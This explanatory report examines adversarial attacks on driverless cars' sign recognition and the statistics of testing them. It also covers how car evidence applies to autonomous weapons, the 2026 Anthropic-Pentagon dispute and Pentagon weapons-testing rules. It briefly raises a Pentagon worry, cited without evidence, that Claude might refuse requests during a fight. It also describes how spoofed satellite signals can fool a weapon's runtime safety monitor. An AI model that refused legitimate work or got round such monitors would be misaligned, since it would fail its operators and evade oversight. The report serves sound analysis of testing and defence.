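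Wang and colleagues tested three published methods of making a sign undetectable. They assumed an attacker who cannot look inside the car's software and so has to develop the altered sign on publicly available recognition programs, hoping it will also work on the car. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, including one that could recognise both. These five pairings of car and sign type, with three methods and two public programs, made 30 combinations, and each was run three times. The cars recognised unaltered signs in every run.

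In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed all three times. In the other two it succeeded all three times, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar programs. Poor reproduction probably doesn't explain the difference, because the reproduced attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the academic programs they were designed for.

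Laboratory results were also a poor guide to which methods would work on commercial cars. One method had a published transfer rate of 89.8% but failed in every run on the cars. Another had a published rate of only 18.9%, but one version of it hid the stop sign from one car every time.

The average of 6.67% applies to an attacker who picks a method and a car at random. Real attackers could rent a car, as the researchers did, and keep whichever methods worked. Both successful combinations of method and car hid stop signs from the same model, in six runs out of six, and that result matters more to an owner of that model than the average does. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer and did not name the model publicly.

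Three runs per combination are very few. Wang and colleagues write that they could not calculate statistical significance for any individual combination, because all three runs of each combination had the same result. An exact confidence interval can still be calculated, but it is wide. Three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 71%, and three successes with one as low as 29%.

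Their estimate that the results apply to at least a third of American cars with sign recognition is also generous. It counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands and added the fifth to conceal which four they had tested. If the untested brand were Toyota, the largest of the five, the share would drop to about 19%. It could be even smaller if other models from the same brands use different systems.

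### Memory that helps and harms

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars remembered signs. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four models still reacted as if the sign were there. Tracking software typically keeps an object in memory for three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

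Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because one moment of recognition is enough to defeat the attack. Suppose that a car has k separate chances to recognise a sign and that the attack defeats each one independently with probability p. The attacker hides the sign for the whole approach with probability

p^k

An attack with a 90% success rate at each of ten independent chances succeeds at all ten only 35% of the time. With a 50% success rate at each, the figure is about 0.1%. In practice the chances are not independent, since a pattern that works at one distance may well work a metre closer. The true figure therefore probably lies somewhere between p^k and p, where p is the success rate at each chance and k is the number of chances.

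The opposite attack, in which the car detects a sign that should not be there, benefits from the same memory. One success is then enough, and its probability is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 50% and there are ten independent chances, the probability of at least one success is 99.9%. An average success rate of 50% over individual camera frames can therefore mean that one attack almost never succeeds while the other almost always does. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier hiding attacks with memory included, some success rates fell from roughly 50% to 90% down to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full knowledge of the recognition program.

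The tests on commercial cars covered only hiding attacks, which memory makes more difficult. The attacks' low overall success rate is therefore no evidence that the same cars would resist false signs. Memory can't fully explain the low rate, because the one car without it resisted all the attacks, while the car that failed to detect the stop sign had it. Differences between the cars' recognition programs probably matter as well.

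The test conditions were also mild. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. A faster car has fewer chances to recognise the sign, so hiding attacks might succeed more often in normal traffic. However, the attacker's pattern would also have to work in worse light and from more angles.

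### From a misread sign to a crash

An attack counted as a success in these tests if the car failed to display the sign to its driver. All four models have a person at the wheel, who can see the altered sign and stop anyway. The success rate therefore does not measure how often the cars would run a stop sign.

A driverless taxi has no such person, but it can have other protection. Its map may already contain the stop sign, and its lidar and radar can detect crossing traffic even if the camera misreads the sign. Its software also tracks other vehicles over time, so one bad camera frame may not change how the taxi drives. Suppose that a taxi approaches an altered stop sign 1,000 times and its camera misses the sign on 100 of them. If the map makes the taxi stop on 90 of those, it runs the sign ten times. If a vehicle is in its path on one of those ten and the taxi fails to brake, it crashes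 once in 1,000 approaches, even though the attack on the camera succeeded 10% of the time.

These numbers are invented, and an attacker who chooses the place and time can make crossing traffic more likely than it is on average. The protections may also fail together if they depend on the same sensor or outdated map. Multiplying separately measured rates could then give a figure that is far too low.

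For other purposes, the component's success rate can underestimate the danger. The cones stopped the whole car without making the camera misread a sign. Extra cross-checks do not necessarily help here, because a car that stops whenever its sensors disagree is easier to stop. The Pony.ai crash in 2021 began with a false alarm about the car's location. A false satellite position could similarly cause a fault that ends the trip, even if it does not steer the car into a wall.

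Most road-sign experiments test attacks meant to cause a traffic violation or a crash, but the people who have interfered with driverless taxis in San Francisco and Los Angeles mostly wanted to stop or damage them. They used cones, hammers and fire, which require no knowledge of machine learning. The laboratory results are therefore a better guide to what a skilled attacker might do one day than to the attacks taxis face now.

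The activists also had to reach each car separately, in full view of its cameras. An altered sign can affect every vulnerable car that passes after the attacker leaves, at least until someone notices it. One sign might therefore affect more cars in a day than a team of activists, even with a much lower success rate per car.

California's new data would not help much in detecting attacks that successfully deceive driverless cars. When a test car brakes hard, its company must state what kind of object the automated system perceived. If false lidar returns made the car brake for a vehicle that did not exist, the company could correctly enter "another vehicle", and the event would look like an ordinary response to traffic.

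### Staged attacks and a count of attempts

Tests on whole vehicles would answer many of these questions. A company could supply several of its taxis, with their usual maps, sensors and remote assistants, and an independent laboratory could stage attacks on a closed track. The testers would record whether the car crashed, broke a traffic rule, stopped or carried on, how long it took to recover and whether it needed help. They would also need runs without attacks for comparison, as in the sign study.

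Such tests need more than three runs. To claim with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, testers need 59 failed attacks in a row. For 1%, they need 299. With 30 combinations of cars, signs and methods, even the 5% claim would take 1,770 runs, so testers would have to choose the most worrying combinations. They should also let the attackers revise their methods after each round, as in the Go experiments. The laboratory could publish the success rates and the threat model without instructions for the attacks.

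The California DMV could ask for such tests as part of the safety case, but it defines the cybersecurity that a safety case must cover as protection against "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and its examples of misuse involve passengers and owners. Interference by a stranger with a cone fits neither category well, though a company could include it among its likely hazards.

Staged tests cannot show how often people attack the cars in service. That requires counting attempts, including those that fail. If people stopped a car 50 times, they could have made 60 attempts, in which case most attempts succeed, or 5,000, in which case 99% fail. Waymo already publishes its driverless miles for each city, so it could also publish the number of attempts and successes there.

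The companies are the obvious source of data on interference, because their cars film what happens around them. California requires test cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and companies must keep the data for three years. The same rule could apply to stops that a company suspects someone caused deliberately. Staff cannot watch every hour of video, but they could review a random sample and use it to estimate the total number of deliberate stops. Sometimes they could not tell whether a person who stepped in front of the car was hostile or careless, so they would need an "unknown" category as well as "deliberate" and "not deliberate".

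Outsiders could check these counts against police reports, emergency calls and repair records. The third-party insurance claims that Waymo has used in its safety studies are less suitable, because a person who smashes a taxi's window has damaged Waymo's own property. With two lists of incidents, a researcher could even estimate how many are missing from both. If a company lists 60 deliberate stops, the emergency dispatchers list 40 and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

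60 × 40 / 20 = 120

The two lists together contain only 80 of the estimated 120 stops. The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make a stop more likely to appear on the other. But a stop that blocks a main road is likely to be on both, so the true total would probably be higher.

Companies have a reason to keep quiet about attacks, since publicity can attract imitators. KSL TV reports that the cone protest drew millions of views online. But companies that keep quiet leave competitors exposed to the same methods, and the cones worked on both Waymo's and Cruise's cars. Companies could share the details of new methods confidentially with each other and give regulators only the number of attempts, the outcomes and the miles driven. The DMV could publish those totals by city and month, without naming the method.

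## Whether driverless-car evidence carries over to weapons

Armed forces publish much less than car companies about how their autonomous systems fail. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, therefore uses driverless cars as a substitute. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, she argues that AI weapons will fail in the same ways as self-driving cars and that simulation alone will not reveal all of these failures. She wants governments to build physical test ranges and agree on common test protocols rather than ban such weapons.

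Her argument is convincing about the kinds of failure to expect. It is much less informative about how often weapons will fail, because car crash rates come from streets where hardly anyone is trying to defeat the cars.

### Failures that designers did not expect

Cummings sorts the crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four groups. In half of them, the car was hit from behind after possibly braking for an obstacle that did not exist. In another 33%, the car responded poorly to another road user's unexpected behaviour. It failed to detect a real object in 10%, and in the remaining 7% it perceived the scene correctly but planned a bad manoeuvre, for example around a bicycle.

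According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the two smaller groups, and the other failures emerged once the cars were on real roads. She bases her warning about simulation on this, since programmers can simulate only the situations they think of. Her main example is the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car predicted a collision at least seven seconds ahead but sped up. Its accelerometers registered the impact, but the software lost track of the woman once she was underneath. A programmer could have written a rule against driving off after hitting a person who then disappears from view, but only after imagining that this might happen.

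The percentages are less dependable than the examples. Cummings calls the false detections "possible" because she infers them from rear-end crashes, and a car that brakes hard for a real hazard can also be hit from behind. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, her earlier position paper, also attributes about 10% of crashes to missed detections, but it attributes twice as many to false detections, which would be 20% rather than 50%. The two papers may have used different data or classified crashes differently.

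She also treats a share of crashes as if it were a rate. She is concerned that self-driving cars are struck from behind in 50% of their crashes, compared with about 30% for human drivers. But suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and a driverless fleet has 32, which matches the 68% reduction IIHS researchers found for Waymo. The human drivers would be struck from behind 30 times and the driverless cars 16 times. Phantom braking is a real defect, but its share of crashes can rise simply because the cars have fewer crashes of other kinds.

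### Test ranges and bans

Cummings expects weapons to have these problems too, because many will rely on similar computer vision. For example, a drone's software might label a truck as a tank with high confidence. This may not matter on a reconnaissance flight, but it does if the drone is armed. Driverless taxis also have remote staff who can help them, and Cummings says all self-driving is really human-assisted driving. Many weapons move too fast for such help, so she argues that people must check them beforehand through testing and certification.

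She is especially worried about generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots. Much of her evidence concerns GPT-4, which in one study produced a successful plan in only about 12% of attempts without substantial human help. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so such results are a poor guide to the models an army could buy in 2026. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, cites a more recent benchmark on which frontier models still gave invented answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions. But recalling facts is a different task from recognising a vehicle in a drone's video.

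Cummings's position on bans depends on the kind of AI. The 2026 paper rejects a general ban as impractical, because a weapon may use the same AI as a smart home device or an airliner's route planner. This isn't a strong objection, since states have banned chlorine as a weapon even though waterworks use it. In the earlier paper, Cummings called for a moratorium on generative AI in the control of any weapon until researchers can predict its hallucinations (made-up outputs) and developers have access to realistic test facilities.

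Physical ranges would expose weapons to glare, dust, vibration and radio interference that a simulator may reproduce badly. But they would not match the experience of driverless cars, whose unexpected failures emerged over millions of miles in public. Cummings acknowledges that the public bore the brunt of that testing and rejects the same approach for weapons. A range would have to make up for its smaller exposure by concentrating on difficult situations. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* also recommends gradual deployment. A force would first let a weapon do only low-risk tasks unsupervised, much as a hospital does with a junior doctor.

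Common protocols will be hard to establish worldwide. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign a joint declaration at a February 2026 summit on military AI. Governments that will not sign a declaration are unlikely to exchange test results. Cummings also proposes partnerships through NATO, which seem more realistic because allies already have reasons to know whether each other's weapons work.

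### What would replace miles and crashes

A military version of the car statistics needs a counterpart for each of the main measures:

| Cars | Weapons | Who collects it |
|---|---|---|
| Mile driven | Flight hour, sortie or engagement | Air forces log flight hours and sorties. The Pentagon has released a strike total for its 2026 campaign against Iran, but a strike is not necessarily an autonomous engagement |
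| Crash | Attack on a wrong target, friendly fire or civilian harm | Armed forces investigate some cases, and outside groups also count civilian deaths. Neither kind of count necessarily shows whether AI contributed |
| Disengagement | Operator's abort or override | Control software can log each one, but outsiders depend on the armed forces to release the logs |
| Human drivers' crash rate | Human crew's error rate at the same task | The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps compared software with human analysts at identifying objects, according to War on the Rocks |

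A system's failure rate can look very different depending on how exposure is measured. Suppose an armed drone flies 10,000 hours, carries out 40 engagements and attacks the wrong target twice. Its failure rate is 0.2 per 1,000 flight hours, or 5% of engagements. Another 10,000 hours of patrols without an engagement would halve the hourly rate, but the drone would be no better at choosing targets. Engagements are therefore a better measure of exposure for attacks on the wrong target, while flight hours suit engine failures and lost radio links.

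Analysts also need to define when an engagement begins. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target. If analysts count only completed sequences, they leave out cases in which the weapon chose a wrong target and the operator stopped it in time, as well as cases in which it never noticed a target it should have attacked. To count both kinds of error, they would have to treat an engagement as beginning when a possible target comes within range.

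The number of aborts, like the number of disengagements, depends on the operators' instructions. It also depends on how long the crew has to react. A crew with four seconds may almost never override the weapon, however often it is wrong. Cummings also warns about automation bias, the tendency of people under pressure to follow a machine's recommendation without question. A very low abort rate could therefore come from an excellent weapon or from a crew that has stopped checking it.

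At least one published comparison provides a human benchmark. In 2024 the Pentagon's Maven software identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, so it made 2.5 times as many errors. But identifying objects is only one step in an engagement, and War on the Rocks points out that the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether the gap has since narrowed. The relevant comparison for an autonomous weapon would be with a human crew that had the same sensors, time limit and enemy.

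### Why the car record may not transfer

Driverless cars accumulate evidence through ordinary use, but a weapon may see little use before a war. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong target in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, testers would need 2,995 consecutive engagements without that error, by the same calculation RAND used for miles driven. Few ranges could stage that many realistic engagements, but a large war could supply them quickly. War on the Rocks reports 13,000 American strikes over 38 days in the Iran campaign. At that rate, 2,995 would take about nine days. However, it describes AI as helping to generate and prioritise targets there, and those strikes provide little evidence of how a weapon would perform without people.

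An enemy who adapts is a more serious obstacle. In 2023 a Russian jet flew close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller, and the US Air Force lost the drone. Cummings writes that the drone had no rules for protecting itself and that the delay in the control link prevented its remote crew from stepping in. She presents this as a failure to cope with uncertainty, but the pilot was acting deliberately, not at random. Years of uneventful flights would have provided little evidence about such an attack, and other pilots could then use the same method.

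Cummings's four groups of crashes would still be useful for describing such failures, but each group's share would change. Missed detections account for only a tenth of the car crashes, partly because cyclists and pedestrians usually want cars to see them. Soldiers use camouflage to cause missed detections and decoys to cause false detections. If a weapon handles camouflage well and decoys badly, the enemy will build more decoys, and false detections could become the most common failure even if they were the rarest in last year's data.

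Failures in war may also go unseen. A taxi company nearly always learns that its car has hit something, but a military may record a strike as a success when its drone has mistaken a truck for a tank and destroyed it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target and investigators recognise ten of them. The recorded error rate would be 1%, although the true rate is 5%. More strikes would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter from a US government commission, calls misidentification the leading cause of inadvertent engagements, but such a ranking can include only discovered mistakes.

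Analysts may not know whether to count a strike as an error, even if the strike is well known. During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces bombed an Iraqi plant with an English sign identifying it as a baby milk factory. The United States said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons. Cummings notes that people still argue over whether the plant was a legitimate target. Better sensors on the aircraft would not have settled the matter.

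Secrecy makes all of this harder to check, and armed forces have better reasons for it than car companies do. An enemy could use a published failure rate under jamming to decide whether to buy more jammers. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* also warns that sharing methods for keeping autonomous weapons within safe limits could help an adversary build more effective ones. It suggests that governments describe their testing process without revealing the technical details of particular weapons. Outsiders could then judge the process, but they still would not know how demanding a test any given weapon had passed.

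### What cars can still teach

These objections rule out using Waymo's injury rate to predict a drone's error rate, but they don't apply to the methods that made the car record useful. An air force that reports three friendly-fire incidents without the number of engagements has not given a failure rate, just as a car company has not if it reports crashes without mileage. This is true whether the air force reports to the public or to a closed parliamentary committee.

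A military version of the 30-second window in the federal car-crash reporting rule would also be useful. It could cover every wrongful attack in which software selected or tracked the target, even if an operator gave the final approval. Otherwise a force could record the software's mistakes as human error. The force should write this rule before deployment, when nobody yet knows which incidents will be embarrassing.

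Armed forces expect interference, so they could also improve on the car data by recording it from the start. For each engagement, they could note whether the enemy used jamming, decoys or camouflage, and whether the weapon still worked. The records would miss some attempts at interference, because nobody notices every decoy that fails, but they would let analysts compare the weapon's performance against enemies that resisted with its performance against unprepared ones.

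Secrecy does not prevent any of this. Independent analysts with security clearances could examine the full records, and the government could publish totals after a delay. Cummings points to commercial aviation, where sharing accident reports was key to solving the problems that automation brought in the 1990s. Allies could share such reports with each other without publishing them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

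In early 2026 the reliability of AI in weapons became part of a contract dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, and the US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most uses but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved.

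Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to partially autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine, and he thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

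Amodei gave no failure rate, test result or threshold for "reliable enough", and Anthropic may not have had any. Eleven days later, in the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that opened its lawsuit against the government, the company said it had "never tested Claude for those uses" and was not confident that Claude would work reliably or safely in lethal autonomous warfare.

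This is a weaker claim than Amodei's, and easier to defend. A company that has not tested its product for a use can honestly say that it has no evidence the product is reliable enough, but not how often the product would fail or whether a competitor's would do better. For a weapon, a lack of evidence is a good reason for caution, because the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to rely on the weapon. But without a threshold, the Pentagon could not know what result would persuade Anthropic to lift the restriction.

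Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say over how it uses the technology, according to an anonymous source in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His argument is about authority, and it could be correct even if Claude were very bad at choosing targets.

Michael came closer to addressing reliability in a podcast interview, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He described a scenario in which a Chinese hypersonic missile left the United States 90 seconds to respond. He said a human operator might not be able to identify the target by eye, while an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would take place in space. He also asked who could oppose a laser that shot down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.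 He said the military was developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

These examples do show that how reliable a system must be depends on the alternative. If people cannot react in 90 seconds, a defence that works 60% of the time may be much better than none. But Michael gave no evidence that Claude would reach 60%, or that a language model is suitable for guiding an interceptor. The attacker in his missile example would also have strong reason to use decoys. And the laser must distinguish hostile drones from friendly ones, so its mistakes could do more harm than those of a weapon in space.

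Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but that he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputed parts of his account. In Pirate Wires, Michael argued for relying on the government's own safeguards, including existing policies and safety qualification tests. These safeguards depend on the Pentagon keeping and enforcing them. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January memo apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

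The Pentagon was also concerned about reliability. Michael told an interviewer he had worried that Claude might go down or refuse a request during a fight, leaving American troops at risk (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic was mainly concerned about the opposite failure, a system that acts when it should not. A useful test would count both kinds of failure, because a developer can reduce either by accepting more of the other. Michael described his worry as a "what if" and cited no case of Claude refusing during an operation. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

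Outside experts were more willing to discuss accuracy. Cummings welcomed Anthropic's position but criticised the AI industry for overselling its technology, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic challenges Pentagon fines after refusal to let its technology be used* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, argued that attention to companies' "red lines" distracted from the more basic problem that generative AI is inaccurate. She said its accuracy is often about 50%, but a general figure like this cannot replace a test of the particular weapon and task.

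The government responded to Anthropic's refusal with sanctions rather than tests. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth said the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The lawsuit was still under way in June, when several civil liberties and industry groups used EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) to support Anthropic's request for a ruling without a trial. By then the Pentagon had gone from allowing one AI company on its most secret networks to allowing eight, and a presidential memorandum had required it to end contracts with companies that restricted its use of their products. War on the Rocks objects that this rewards suppliers for imposing fewer limits while the Pentagon cannot independently check what they deliver.

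The Iran campaign may have produced some of the missing evidence. Central Command used Claude, through the Maven system, to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to War on the Rocks. If the records survive, analysts could reassess a random sample of those targets without seeing Claude's recommendations. The sample would have to include targets that people approved, because checking only the rejected ones would miss every mistake by Claude that its users failed to catch.

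## How the Pentagon tests autonomous weapons

Emil Michael's argument for relying on the government's own safeguards depends on Pentagon tests exposing unreliable weapons before troops receive them. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main rule on these tests. It requires enough testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A countermeasure is an action meant to defeat a system, such as jamming it or using decoys or camouflage.

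This is a suitable aim for a weapon, but the policy does not define how much confidence is enough. Since 2025 the Pentagon has also had far fewer independent staff to judge whether a weapon has met that aim.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In its original 2012 directive, the Department of Defense wrote that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked against adaptive adversaries. The 2023 revision replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, calls a softer requirement. It is softer, but no finite test can ensure that a weapon works. Testers can reach a given level of confidence, but someone has to set that level first.

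The directive leaves it to officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary also oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. For the AI parts, the directive asks for testable requirements that put the department's ethical principles into practice, and it makes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for guidance on testing them. A drone's engine could therefore have a precise requirement before officials had agreed on one for the software that picks its targets.

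The phrase "realistic and practicable countermeasures" was also new in 2023. It is a rough threat model, so testers don't have to prepare for an enemy with unlimited means. But they do have to decide what is practicable, and a method can look far-fetched until someone uses it. For example, a Russian fighter pilot dumped fuel on a drone in 2023, a method few testers would have listed beforehand.

The directive requires a weapon to stop or get input from its operator if it cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. An enemy can prevent the weapon from getting that input by jamming its radio link, so testers need to find out what the weapon does when the link is jammed.

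Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The main exemptions are for semi-autonomous weapons and for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. To be exempt, these supervised systems must target missiles, drones or other objects, not people. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need", according to the defence news site Breaking Defense.

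A modified version of an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those in the original review. It is less clear whether a weapon needs new approval when only the enemy has changed. A separate provision requires officials to watch for changes in a weapon's design or operating environment that call for more testing, and a new enemy tactic should count as such a change.

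The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. It therefore probably does not cover software that only recommends targets to people, as Claude did through Maven in the Iran campaign, even though a wrong recommendation can kill as many people as a wrong decision by a drone.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by October. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a revision "compresses" testing (Gallego, 2026).

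Gallego's letter also describes how an enemy might try to make an American weapon kill civilians or allied troops in a country that hosts American bases, in the hope that the country would restrict the use of those bases. A test that measured only how often decoys saved the enemy's tanks would miss this kind of attack. Testers would also need an opposing team that tried to make the weapon attack friendly or civilian vehicles, and a separate count of those attacks.

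### The testing guidebook of 2025

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends, but does not mandate, methods for meeting these requirements. It mainly covers developmental testing, in which engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions.

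It acknowledges that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or untestable, and that nobody knows how a machine-learning component will perform in situations that testers have not tried. Responsibility for safety also shifts from the user to the designers, developers and testers. A soldier about to fire a rifle can wait if a child steps into view, but a drone will wait only if somebody prepared it for that situation.

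The recommended process begins by breaking the mission into tasks. For example, a drone might have to fly to an area, search it, recognise an armoured vehicle, check that the vehicle is inside the permitted zone and then attack. Engineers can test recognition on thousands of stored images long before the drone flies. But the mission is less reliable than its individual tasks. If each of the five tasks succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, the mission succeeds about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). An enemy can also make several tasks fail together. False satellite signals, for example, could send the drone to the wrong area and make it misjudge the boundary of the permitted zone. Testers therefore have to fly complete missions as well.

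Testers are meant to run new trials after each change to a weapon and accumulate results over its life. Results from older versions are useful only to the extent that those versions resemble the new one. Engineers can also combine live, virtual and constructive tests. In live tests, people use real equipment. In virtual tests, people operate simulated equipment, and in constructive tests, the computer simulates the people too. For example, a few real drones might fly among hundreds of simulated ones, which would be much cheaper than using real drones for all of them.

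In adversarial testing, a team tries to make the weapon fail. This method comes closest to simulating the adaptive adversary in the directive. The guidebook covers it in only two or three of its nearly 200 pages, though a separate section covers exploitable weaknesses. Testers should let the opposing team change its methods after seeing the results, as in the Go experiments.

The guidebook also recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording what the software perceived and decided as well as what the weapon did. Suppose the drone attacks the right tank because it has learned to recognise tank tracks in the sand. It would pass every test in the desert, and the error would show only on a paved road. A record of what it had recognised could expose the problem earlier. Such records would also help investigators tell whether a decoy had worked or the drone had missed.

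Runtime assurance adds protection during the mission. A separate program, like the safety monitor in a driverless car, takes over if the drone breaks a rule, such as leaving the permitted zone. This only works if the program has trustworthy information. If it uses satellite signals to locate the drone, an enemy can fake them to make a drone outside the zone appear to be inside. The enemy can also make a drone inside the zone appear to be outside, so that the program sends it home. That is enough for an enemy who only wants to avoid being hit, just as stopping a taxi was enough for the activists with traffic cones.

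Testers can assemble all of this into an assurance case. For the drone, they might claim that it attacks only armoured vehicles when used in open country, by day, and against the countermeasures they tried. The guidebook also discusses task-based certification, in which a force approves a system for particular tasks, much as it qualifies a pilot for one type of aircraft. This keeps the claim close to the evidence, but the safeguard fails if a commander under pressure sends the drone into a town.

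### From 29 trials to 1,740

By the formula RAND used for miles, testers can claim 90% reliability with 95% confidence after 29 trials without a failure, and 99% reliability after 299. These numbers apply to one set of conditions. Suppose the drone must work against five countermeasures (radio jamming, false satellite signals, decoys, camouflage nets and smoke), in three kinds of weather and against four types of target, which makes 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 combinations. To make a separate claim for each combination, testers need 60 × 29 = 1,740 trials for 90% reliability and 60 × 299 = 17,940 for 99%.

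If all 1,740 trials succeed, the testers can claim 90% reliability for every combination at once, because a drone less than 90% reliable in even one combination would have at most a 5% chance of passing that combination's trials. The claim is weaker if the force approves whichever combinations pass. A drone slightly less than 90% reliable in all 60 would pass in about three by luck, and the force would approve it for those. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5%, each combination needs 68 trials, or 4,080 in total.

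Even a drone that is 99% reliable in all conditions would almost certainly not pass this test, because it would fail about 17 times in 1,740 trials and the test allows no failures. Testers can allow one failure per combination, but then each combination needs 46 trials instead of 29, for a total of 2,760. This raises the drone's chance of passing in any one combination from 75% to 92%.

Testers could do far less testing by running just 29 trials, each in a randomly chosen combination of conditions. If the weapon succeeded in all of them, the result would support 90% reliability averaged over the 60 combinations, but an average is a poor guide when an enemy chooses the conditions. A drone that always fails in one combination and never in the other 59 has an average reliability of 98.3%, and it would pass all 29 random trials 61% of the time. An enemy who discovers the combination in which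 it fails can use that countermeasure, expose only that type of vehicle and wait for that weather.

### Fewer trials, more assumptions

Designed experiments can reduce the number of trials without ignoring the conditions. They vary several conditions at once, so that each trial gives information about the countermeasure, the weather and the target. A statistical model then estimates a separate effect for each:

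log-odds of success = baseline + countermeasure effect + weather effect + target effect

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The model has ten quantities instead of 60 separate success rates. They are one baseline, four effects for the countermeasures, two for the weather and three for the targets, with each effect measured from a reference condition.

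With 300 trials, or five per combination, each countermeasure appears in 60 trials. Success in all 60 would support 95% reliability against that countermeasure, averaged over the weather and targets in the test. Meeting the same standard in each of the 60 combinations would take 59 trials per combination, or 3,540 in total.

The saving depends on assuming that the effects add up. Smoke or fog alone might do little, while the two together blind the drone's camera. Testers can add terms for such pairs, but the model then has 36 quantities. Adding terms for all groups of three conditions brings it back to 60, which eliminates the saving in quantities.

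An even smaller design can include every pair of conditions at least once in 20 trials. Each trial uses a different one of the 20 pairs of countermeasure and target, and testers vary the weather so that each type also occurs with every countermeasure and every target. This is a good way to find gross faults early. But 40 of the 60 combinations remain untried, and a fault that appears only one time in five under a particular combination will usually be missed.

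Simulation can fill some of these gaps. A computer can run each combination 10,000 times in a night, which gives a very precise success rate for the simulated drone. Whether the real drone has the same rate depends on how well the programmers modelled its sensors, the weather and the countermeasures. Checking this requires live trials, and the same arithmetic applies. If the simulator gives 99% and the real drone succeeds in 29 trials out of 29, its true reliability could still be only 90%. Two failures in 30 trials would be stronger evidence, but against the simulator's figure, because a drone that was 99% reliable would fail at least that often less than 4% of the time.

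Simulators are better suited to searching for failures than to certifying a failure rate. An opposing team can attack the simulated drone thousands of times, keep the methods that worked and try them on the real drone. If a method also works in a live trial, testers have found a real weakness, however crude the simulator was. If nothing works, they have learned less, and Cummings's warning about relying on simulation alone still applies.

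All of these trial counts are also valid only if later trials are like earlier ones, which stops being true once the opposing team learns. If ten attacks fail and the next ten succeed, the average success rate is 50%, but the 100% rate over the last ten is a much better forecast of the next attack. Testers should therefore report results, and the opposing team's effort, by round.

### Separating heat and wind from an opponent

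Weapons often fail in tests for reasons unrelated to an enemy, such as overheated batteries, software crashes or wind that pushes a drone off course. If testers attribute these failures to jamming, they will overestimate the strength of the attack and may fix the wrong part. The opposite mistake, attributing the effects of jamming to bad weather, makes the weapon look safer from attack than it is.

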